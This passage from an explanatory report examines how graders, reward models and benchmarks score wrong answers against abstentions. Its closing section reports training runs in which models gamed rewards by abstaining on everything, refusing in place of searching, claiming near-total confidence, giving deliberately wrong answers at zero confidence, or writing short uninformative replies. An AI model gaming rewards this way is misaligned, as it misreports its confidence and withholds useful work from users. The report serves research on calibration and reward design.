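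Too strong a correction can also remove useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured how well the highest-scoring label tracked correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with the standard correction, but fell to 0.01 when the correction was 1.5 times as strong.

These tests use short answers with strong, formulaic hedges. Graders might respond differently to a tag such as "[invented]" on one sentence of a letter, so a trainer would have to test that separately.

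### Errors that graders let through

A grader can also be too lenient. In EMBER, the judges passed between 8% and 53% of GPT-4's plain wrong answers, even with the reference answer in view. Some of these cases are debatable. For a question about when jelly beans became associated with Easter, the benchmark accepts "the early 20th century" although the reference answer is the 1930s. Since the human annotators also disagreed with about 13% of the labels, the true miss rates could be somewhat lower.

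Length can mislead a grader too. Kalai and colleagues note that judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems by lengthening right answers from about 170 words to about 480. The older DeBERTa model chose the right answer over a wrong one only 49.5% of the time at normal length, but 83.7% when the right answer was lengthened. It was evidently choosing by length, so it would probably favour a long wrong answer as well.

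Newer models wrongly favor short answers instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the right answer was long. This bias could lower the scores of marked approximations, because labelling every sentence of a letter makes it longer. But tags add far fewer words than the rewrites in this test did.

Reward models can also reward errors that the user has suggested. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. If the woman wrote that she vaguely remembered something about chapel, a grader with this bias might give a higher score to a letter that presented the chapel as fact.

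EMBER's question-answering test doesn't show how much a reference answer helps, because every judge had one. Gunjal and colleagues gained about 8 points by giving the judge a reference, but the gain was in the trained model's score, not in the share of errors the judge caught. Retrieved documents, like reference answers, should help judges check public facts. For the aunt's letter, neither exists beyond the notes, so judges would probably miss more errors there than they do on trivia questions.

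### When the grading instructions cause the problem

Sometimes a judge follows its instructions accurately and still penalizes doubt. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a judge that agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to single-answer factual questions, in a sample of 50 answers per model. Both followed instructions to mark "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate was right. This rule stops a model from getting credit for one correct date in a list of several, but it also means that a model that has correctly narrowed a birthday to two dates scores no better than one that invents a date. High agreement can't reveal this problem because the annotator applied the same rule.

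WildBench, which uses judges to score replies to real user requests, has a more serious problem: it could score an abstention below a partly fabricated answer. It is the only benchmark that Kalai and colleagues found to give any credit for "I don't know". But on its scale of 1 to 10, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6.

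Suppose an abstention gets 3.5, a reply with fabrications 5.5 and a fully correct one 9. The general formula for the threshold, (a − w)/(c − w), gives

(3.5 − 5.5)/(9 − 5.5) = −0.57.

A negative threshold means that answering scores higher than abstaining even when the model is certain to fabricate. If the scores are rescaled so that abstaining earns 0 and a correct reply earns 1, the fabricated reply earns +0.36 instead of a penalty.

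Lowering the score for fabrication would help, but not enough to make a model cautious. Even if a fabricated reply got the minimum score of 1, the threshold would be only 2.5/8, or 31%. For a threshold of 75%, an abstention would have to score 7, which is hard to justify on a scale that measures helpfulness.

The example is based on the scale's wording, and Kalai and colleagues say only that the scale may encourage guessing. A judge could give a completely false reply less than 5, since it doesn't help the user either. But under the instructions, a refusal in the lost letter example would get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help, while a fluent letter with invented details could get 5 or 6.

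### How missed errors shrink the penalty

Even a well-designed penalty is weaker than it looks if the judge misses errors. Suppose a share k of wrong answers pass as correct. These earn 1 point, while the rest lose L, so the expected penalty for a wrong answer is

L′ = (1 − k)L − k = L − k(1 + L).

With L = 3 and half of the errors passing, the expected penalty is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The threshold for answering is then L′/(1 + L′), which simplifies to

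t′ = (t − k)/(1 − k).

In this example, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%. A trainer who thinks the model will answer only when it is 75% sure has given it a reason to answer when it is 51% sure. If k is at least t, the penalty disappears and guessing is never worse than abstaining.

The trainer can compensate by raising the penalty. To restore a threshold of 75% when half of the errors pass, L has to be 7, since 7 − 0.5 × 8 = 3. But when the judge wrongly fails a right answer, the higher penalty lowers the model's score from 1 to −7, rather than to −3 as with L = 3.

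To include both kinds of mistake, let g be the share of right answers that pass. Answering beats abstaining when the overall chance of passing is above t, which means

q > (t − k)/(g − k).

The table applies this to EMBER's pass rates for GPT-4's answers, with L = 3 and an intended threshold of 0.75.

| Judge | Threshold with missed errors only | Threshold with both kinds of mistake | Threshold for a hedged answer |
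|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.76 | never worthwhile |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.52 | never worthwhile |

GPT-4o's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel for plain answers, so the threshold is close to the intended one. But GPT-4o passes only 73.7% of correct hedged answers, below the 75% needed to break even. A model certain of its answer would therefore score better by saying "I don't know" than by giving the answer with a hedge.

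Scoring marked answers separately reduces this problem. In the earlier five-outcome example, the model loses only 0.9 points when the grader fails a correct marked answer, and marking was the best reply for q between 0.22 and 0.86. With GPT-4o's pass rates, and assuming the grader always notices the mark, that range becomes 0.17 to 0.81. With Llama-3-8B's pass rates, it shrinks to 0.27 to 0.34, so the model should almost never mark its answers. The choice of judge can therefore matter more than the exact rewards.

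### From a biased grader to a trained model

These calculations show which reply would score best if pass rates stayed fixed, but pass rates change during training because the model's replies change. A judge that misses 18% of GPT-4's errors may miss a far larger share of a model's errors once that model has learned which ones the judge overlooks.

A reward model's bias can also have little effect because the model being trained rarely writes anything that triggers it. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B twice with PPO and the same uncorrected reward model. One run used 20,480 ordinary prompts. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked the model to state its confidence. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was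 overconfident at every confidence level.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | nearly 100% |
| The same prompts, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% |

With ordinary prompts, the model's stated confidence hardly changed, and calibration error fell because the model got more answers right. When training included stated confidences, the reward model could favour the high ones, and the model ended up claiming near certainty almost every time. Correcting the reward model reversed this. The bias therefore affected only one of the two training runs, and an audit of the reward model alone would not have shown which.

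Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO generally worsens calibration, but for Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of their twelve comparisons. When Mistral-7B answered directly, its calibration error rose slightly on five of six datasets. Fein and colleagues did not train models against their reward models, and they caution that the starting model, training algorithm and sampling method may also affect which biases a model picks up.

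## Measurements: how released models trade errors against refusals

Developers rarely publish the rewards they use in training, but anyone with access to a released model can count how often it answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. These counts are available for large commercial models, which most of the training experiments did not cover. They also show how much a model's ranking depends on how the tester scores errors.

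### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini and o4-mini all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no scoring rule and then with an instruction to always give their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
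| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | – |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | – |

If errors carry no penalty, the score is the percentage correct, and o4-mini leads GPT-5-mini by 20.6 to 16.0. With a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5-mini leads by more than 50 points. OpenAI's 2025 essay gave somewhat different figures but showed the same reversal. The two models tie at a penalty of 0.08, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone willing to accept 12 extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

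When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy under the first prompt came from declining to answer more often, not from having less knowledge.

When GPT-5-mini guessed instead of abstaining, its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the added guesses were right, so abstaining on those questions was sensible under any penalty above about 0.1 per wrong answer. But only 43% of the answers it gave when it was free to abstain were right. Its score is still negative with a penalty of 1 because breaking even requires 50%.

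### A consistency check with and without a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing fabrication. The model answers each question twice, independently, and gives the user the first answer if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise, it abstains.

The researchers tested this in February 2026 on four models with default settings. The percentages in the table are for prompts with no scoring rule, and the error rates are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns give the average score per question when the prompt stated the rule, first without the check and then with it.

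| Model | Correct / wrong, no check | Correct / wrong, with check | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

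When no rule was stated, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third of the errors from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When a rule was stated, the check improved every score, including accuracy.

Accuracy rose because the researchers changed the procedure. When the rule stated that errors carried no penalty, they replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. The result still supports their argument, since a developer can only switch procedures this way if the prompt states which score applies. Under a hidden penalty of 1, the original check would have been the better choice, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, for example.

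Stating the scoring rule in the prompt helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so much of its apparent gap behind GPT-5 came from caution, as with GPT-5-mini.

#### When silence would have scored higher

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0.

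With a penalty of 3, a negative score means the model gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one. This is a sign of overconfidence and not merely ignorance, because a model that kept to the stated threshold would have a positive expected score on every answer, however few it gave.

Grader errors probably explain little of this. If the grader wrongly failed 3% of a perfect model's answers, the model would still score 0.88 with a penalty of 3 and 0.70 with a penalty of 9.

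### What the best-known benchmarks reward

The review of ten benchmarks by Kalai and colleagues helps explain why developers might tolerate this overconfidence. They started from four leaderboards popular in mid-2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while the SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam leaderboards each cover a single test.

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. They include tests of multiple-choice science, competition mathematics, instruction-following and programming. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, gives a faulty fix the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find a fix. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, can score an abstention below a partly fabricated reply.

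Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, separately from its main score. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. A model can get every question wrong and still be perfectly calibrated, as with the deliberately wrong answers discussed earlier, and a model that got every question right at 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error.

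The selection leaves out less prominent tests. One of HELM's hundreds of evaluations, on social bias, includes questions whose right answer is that the information given is insufficient. But like the earlier rewards for spotting unanswerable questions, these don't test whether a model recognizes a gap in its own knowledge.

At least one major leaderboard has since begun to penalize errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience, a test that penalizes them, among the nine tests in the company's main index of model ability. This partly meets the demand in the OpenAI essay by Kalai and colleagues that the main scoreboards stop rewarding lucky guesses, though the other eight tests could still reward them.

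### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience originally contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were difficult for leading models. Models answer from memory, without search tools.

The prompt asks for the answer alone, without an explanation, and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. It doesn't state the penalty, so it is only halfway to an open rubric. Another language model then sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The main score is

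100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

A model loses 1 point for each error and earns 0 for abstentions and partially correct answers. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues consider this a limitation and suggest lowering the penalty to 0.5. Many models would then outscore one that always abstains, but guessing would also raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one in three.

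They also report a hallucination rate:

i/(p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model got wrong out of all those it failed to get fully right. It is easy to confuse with the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which can be very different. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. But Haiku abstained far more often. It got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. Leaving out partially correct answers, about 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's, so Haiku's answers were no more reliable.

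A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. Around September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate of any model, at 1%. A model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it presumably abstained on nearly every question.

### The latest standings

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The table includes both published figures and approximate figures calculated from them.

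| Model | Version and date | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | v1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, around April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, around September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

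The best net score on the original questions was 4.8 in November 2025. It rose to 33 in spring 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 44 by about September.

A model can improve its net score without becoming more cautious. Claude Fable 5.1 answered far more of the original questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.1 and made fewer errors. But when it didn't answer correctly, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain, and its hallucination rate was higher than Opus 4.1's. Most of the improvement in net score therefore came from greater knowledge.

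On v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of correct answers was about nine percentage points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, but its error rate was about 17 percentage points lower. Claude Fable 5.1 would rank higher if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point. With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2, compared with 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46. These figures imply that it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly and gave no answer or a partial one to roughly half or more.

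### False-answer rates and stated confidence

AA-Omniscience doesn't show whether a model abstained on questions it would have answered correctly. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* by asking models for their best guess after every abstention. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects, and changed only the prompts.

The paper's own prompt, also called I-CALM, stated a score of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also instructed the model to state its confidence and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results per hundred questions, calculated from the published rates. The false-answer rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given.

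| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right guesses withheld | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 53% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 26 | 22% |
| Show only the answers with the highest stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 | 8 | 32% |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 9 | 36% |

The plain instruction to admit uncertainty had the lowest false-answer rate, but it led the model to withhold more right answers than it gave. With the same instruction, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. Zong and colleagues call this impractical and prefer I-CALM, which kept about four-fifths of GPT-5 mini's right answers.

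Under their own announced payoffs, however, the plain instruction scores higher than I-CALM, at about 45 points per hundred questions against about 34. Abstaining on everything would score 40. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence, but about 64% of the answers under I-CALM were right. If abstaining earned nothing, the two prompts would tie at about 16 points. The objection that the plain instruction is impractical therefore depends on a right answer being worth more, relative to an abstention, than it is under these payoffs.

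When the researchers showed only the answers in which GPT-5 mini stated the most confidence, and set the cut-off to match how often it answered under I-CALM, slightly fewer answers were wrong than with I-CALM. But the model's stated confidence was more accurate under I-CALM, with a calibration error of 0.10 over all questions, compared with 0.17 without it. On average over the three models tested, I-CALM was also better at getting models to abstain on questions they would have got wrong.

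### Would people use a model that abstains on half their questions?

GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, and the consistency check made Grok 4 abstain on about 49%. A developer might reasonably worry that users would leave a model that abstains this often for one that always answers. The more cautious model would then prevent few errors in practice, because those users would get wrong answers from the other model instead.

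These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because Jackson and colleagues deliberately chose questions that are hard for leading models, and most people's everyday questions are easier. The objection that people would stop using a model that abstains is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

With a stated rule, a developer wouldn't have to choose one level of caution for everyone. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA, but answered 98.5% of the questions when told to guess. A product could offer the level of caution as a setting, with a cautious mode for medical questions and a bolder one for a pub quiz. Anyone who didn't change the setting would get the developer's default.

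A marked guess is another way to avoid choosing between errors and refusals, because the user sees both the answer and a warning. Its usefulness depends on how often the guesses the model would otherwise withhold are right. On SimpleQA, only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's withheld guesses were right. On PopQA, with the plain instruction to admit uncertainty, about 36% were. Under the rewards in the earlier worked example, a marked guess scores better than abstaining when its chance of being right is above 22%, so on average only the PopQA guesses would be worth showing.

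Marking an answer as uncertain also requires the user to heed the warning. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers from people who ignore warnings.

### Do any of these tests credit a marked guess?

None of the main scores has a separate reward for guesses that the model marks as guesses. Kalai and colleagues classify every SimpleQA reply as correct, wrong or no answer. Zong and colleagues record confidence but do not use it in their payoffs.

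The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include an example of a marked guess. Asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, the model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the instructions classify the reply as not attempted because the model said it didn't know.

The guess therefore scores the same as giving no answer. The example doesn't show whether a milder hedge, such as "I think it was Carl Ginet", would count as an answer, but the instruction to give only the answer discourages both kinds of hedge.

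Longer tasks would give models more opportunities to mark their guesses. Another of the company's tests, Harvey LAB-AA, checks legal documents written by AI agents against the source material. According to Artificial Analysis, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This rule penalizes fabrication, but it doesn't by itself reward a model for pointing out which passages are uncertain.

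### Why a low error rate doesn't reveal its cause

Gemini 4 Carbon's developers may have trained it with a larger penalty for errors than Claude Fable 5.1's developers used, but the scores are also consistent with other explanations. Gemini 4 Carbon could have learned caution from example answers, or it might compare several possible answers while reasoning, much like the consistency check. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini may also differ in their training data, size and reasoning as well as in their rewards.

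Changing only the prompt can alter the results as much as switching models does. One instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5% on SimpleQA, and another raised it from 3% to 71% on PopQA. A test with a single prompt therefore can't separate what a model learned in training from how it responds to that prompt.

Memorizing public questions probably accounts for little of the AA-Omniscience ranking. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions, which developers could train on, and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

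To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer would need to publish how often a model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer, along with the same figures for a model trained identically except for the reward.

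## Training runs in which the scheme was gamed

A model's reward can rise during training without any improvement in the behaviour the trainer wanted. The model may have learned to give replies that the scoring rule rewards too much, or replies that are safe but useless. Researchers have seen several of these failures in training runs, but have so far only predicted others from the incentives.

### Abstaining on everything

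Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain even on questions it can answer. The penalty should make it abstain only when it is likely to be wrong.

In one simulation, half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones.

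A model that answers everything loses about 1.5 points per question. If training can only make the model more or less willing to answer in general, its average score improves as it answers less, so it stops answering easy questions too. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate setting for each question would settle close to the intended threshold. But real models use the same parameters for all questions, so learning to abstain on one can affect the others.

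#### Why training doesn't bring the answers back

Suppose the model answers a question with probability p, and a number v inside the model sets p through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If answering earns m points on average, the expected reward is pm. Raising v slightly changes that reward at the rate

p(1 − p)m.

For an easy question, m is 0.45. The rate is about 0.11 when p is 0.5, but only 0.00045 when p is 0.001. Answering would still earn more reward on average than abstaining, but training would barely push the model toward it. In a GRPO group, all eight replies would probably be abstentions scoring 0, so there would be no better reply to reinforce.

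Trainers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's reward as it moves away from its starting behaviour. This does little to pull the model back, because the pull on v is proportional to p(1 − p)(v − v₀), where v₀ is the starting value, so it fades along with the reward signal. The total penalty is also small. For a model that initially answers 88% of questions, the penalty for always abstaining is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, before weighting. With a typical weight of 0.01, that is 0.02 points, while the model gains about 1.3 points by no longer answering.

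If one v controls every question, then once p is small, v falls at a rate of about Dp, where D is the average loss from answering. This makes p fall at a rate of about Dp². After a training time of t, p is about 1/(Dt), and the average reward, −Dp, rises towards zero as −1/t. The rise looks like progress on a chart, but the warning sign is that the reward levels off near zero, which is what a model earns by never answering. The best policy in the example would earn about 0.23.

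#### When the collapse happens

The collapse requires three conditions:

- answering everything loses points on average, because the average chance of being right is below the threshold;
- the questions share an internal signal with a limited range, so the model can't easily treat them separately;
- abstaining is one of the actions that the reward trains.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. For example, with a penalty of 1, the threshold in the simulation is 50%, and the model keeps answering because its average chance of being right is 55%.

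The simulated model starts out overconfident, answering about 88% of questions, and distinguishes only weakly between easy and hard ones. These features make the collapse easier to understand, but neither seems essential to it. The simulated model also stopped answering when it had a strong signal of difficulty, and a real model collapsed even though it started out much more cautious.

#### Collapse in real models

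Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions for which answering everything lost points. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

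In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the spread of the scores in these runs, so that step can't have caused the collapse.

In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to abstain. It still collapsed within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000 more before recovering. By the end, its median probability of answering was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still withheld many answers.

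The logic-puzzle runs by Mohamadi and colleagues fit the same pattern. With a penalty of 1, answering every puzzle would have earned points, and the model kept solving most of them. With penalties of 10 and 20, answering every puzzle would have lost points. The penalty of 10 led to a temporary collapse, and the penalty of 20 led to a permanent one.

However, a model can lose points on average without collapsing. Without retrieved documents, the Llama model in *TruthRL* gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones before training, but it kept nearly all of its right answers after training with a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues built their question mixtures to meet the first condition, and they haven't tested refusals in the model's own words.

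Once answers become rare, GRPO's division also cancels the size of the penalty, which is the problem He and colleagues identified. This moves the confidence threshold for answering towards 50%. On questions where the model's chance of being right is between 50% and the intended threshold, the answer rate then settles at a level that depends on the group size, not the penalty. Discarding groups with identical scores and sampling new ones doesn't help, because the average update per sampled reply stays the same.

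#### Keeping abstention out of training

Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, much as in RLCR. After training, the developer withholds low-confidence answers. Since the model never abstains in training, it can't get stuck abstaining.

They recommend giving correctness a weight greater than 1, the weight RLCR uses. Under RLCR, an honest model with probability q of being right receives an average reward of q², so raising q from 0 to 1% adds only 0.0001 points. With a weight of 2, the average reward is q + q², and the same improvement adds about 0.01.

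Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way raised the share of answers above the confidence cut-off from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% and 94% on the same two measures. A small added component read the confidence from the models' internal state, so these runs didn't test confidence written in words. The RLCR experiments did, and their models didn't collapse, though one withheld many correct answers at a high cut-off.

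Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, also make the decision outside the language model. A small network reads the model's internal activations as it works and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a set value, the system stops the reply. On olympiad mathematics, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. With 90% of its replies stopped, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the other methods. Making the decision outside the model avoids the risk of a collapse in training, but a strict cut-off still loses correct answers, in this case about 10 of the model's 16 per hundred problems.

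### Refusing instead of searching

A model that uses a search engine may need several steps to find an answer, but only one to refuse. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require combining several facts. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. The table compares fixed rewards for refusing with the paper's own method, AWA-RL, which varies that reward. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

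| Starting model | Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search examples | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| No search examples | 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| No search examples | AWA-RL | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| Fine-tuned on search examples | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned on search examples | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuned on search examples | AWA-RL | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

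A reward of 0.05 for refusing should make refusal worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is below 5%. The model could learn to answer about half the questions, so always refusing gave up most of the available reward.

This probably happened because the model learned to refuse before it learned to search. Suppose a group contains seven failed searches and one refusal. Only the refusal scores above zero, and after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, its adjustment is about +2.6 whether refusing earned 0.05 or 1. The fine-tuned model could already search, so more of its groups would have included correct answers that scored higher than refusing.

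#### Setting the reward by question

AWA-RL first estimates p, the rate at which a version of the model that never abstains gets each question right. The minimum estimate is 5%. The basic reward for refusing is then

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, refusing pays better than answering when p is below 50%. At γ = 0.2, the setting in the table, the cut-off is about 25%. A question with p = 0.3 then gives 0.21 for refusing, less than the 0.3 that the model can expect from answering.

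The second part adjusts the reward based on how often the model refuses across the batch. If the model refuses 50% of the time when the estimates imply 25%, the reward for refusing the same question falls from 0.21 to −0.19. If the model refuses too rarely, the reward rises.

The fine-tuned model answered about four more questions per hundred correctly with AWA-RL than with a fixed reward of 0.2, and gave almost the same number of wrong answers. AWA-RL also prevented the collapse in the model without search examples. The value of γ still matters, since at γ = 1 that model answered only 32.2% of the questions correctly.

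The correction's design has two weaknesses. When refusing scores below 0, fabricating an answer scores higher even if the model has no chance of being right. And if the model already refused every question, all the replies in a group would get the same low score and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce, so the correction has to work before the collapse is complete.

### Marks that tell the user nothing

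If marking a correct answer is not penalized, the model maximizes its reward by marking everything, as derived earlier. In the experiments described so far, no one reported a language model learning to put a disclaimer on every reply, so that remains a prediction. Leng and colleagues did observe an uninformative mark of the opposite kind, when their model learned to claim nearly 100% confidence almost every time.

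Image captions provide the closest example of excessive hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes it as a common form of reward hacking, in which a model avoids definite errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B". Captions lose points for too many hedges, and the judge also counts a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite statement. Calling a clearly red awning "red or orange" would therefore be an error, while "possibly a dog" could be fine for a blurred shape. Checking hedges against the image is better targeted than counting them, but the judge needs access to the evidence.

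For factual questions, listing several answers is a predictable way to exploit a lenient grader. Suppose a model gives 14 March a 30% chance of being someone's birthday and 3 June a 20% chance. If the grader accepts any reply that contains the right date, listing both raises the chance of credit from 30% to 50%. Requiring every candidate to be right would prevent this. A trainer who wants to give some credit for narrowing the possibilities could instead divide the credit by the number of candidates. Listing both dates would then earn 0.25 on average, less than the 0.3 for naming only the more likely date. None of these experiments tested that rule.

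A model can also make its confidence accurate by giving a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task where the model predicted the next draw from past draws. When the reward combined correctness with the logarithmic score, the model gave the wrong answer −1 and stated a confidence of 0. When the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score, it answered 1 and stated a confidence of 0.25.

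The same logarithmic reward didn't lead to this trick on HotpotQA, where accuracy remained reasonable. By the earlier calculation, the trick would probably have increased the reward on many of these questions, but the model apparently never learned it. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether the trick appears depends on the data and model size, so the Brier score is the safer choice.

### Shorter, vaguer and off-topic answers

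Rewards for factual accuracy can encourage a model to write less. In the earlier example of a 20-claim biography, cutting the text to 5 claims would raise the chance of an error-free text from 36% to 77%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used an all-or-nothing reward of this kind. A judge compared each reply with documents from the web and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Training cut the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This was an improvement, since almost all the removed claims were wrong.

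In a test with a KL weight of 0.001, the model learned to game the same reward by giving very short, uninformative replies. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. But the main 8-billion-parameter model kept its general quality at 0.001, so one weight may not suit every run.

For short questions, the reward gave 1 for "I don't know", the same as for a correct answer. In theory, the model could therefore maximize its reward by abstaining unless it was certain. On PopQA, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. Chen, Asai and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the correct answers. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the result doesn't show what longer training would do.

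#### True statements about something else
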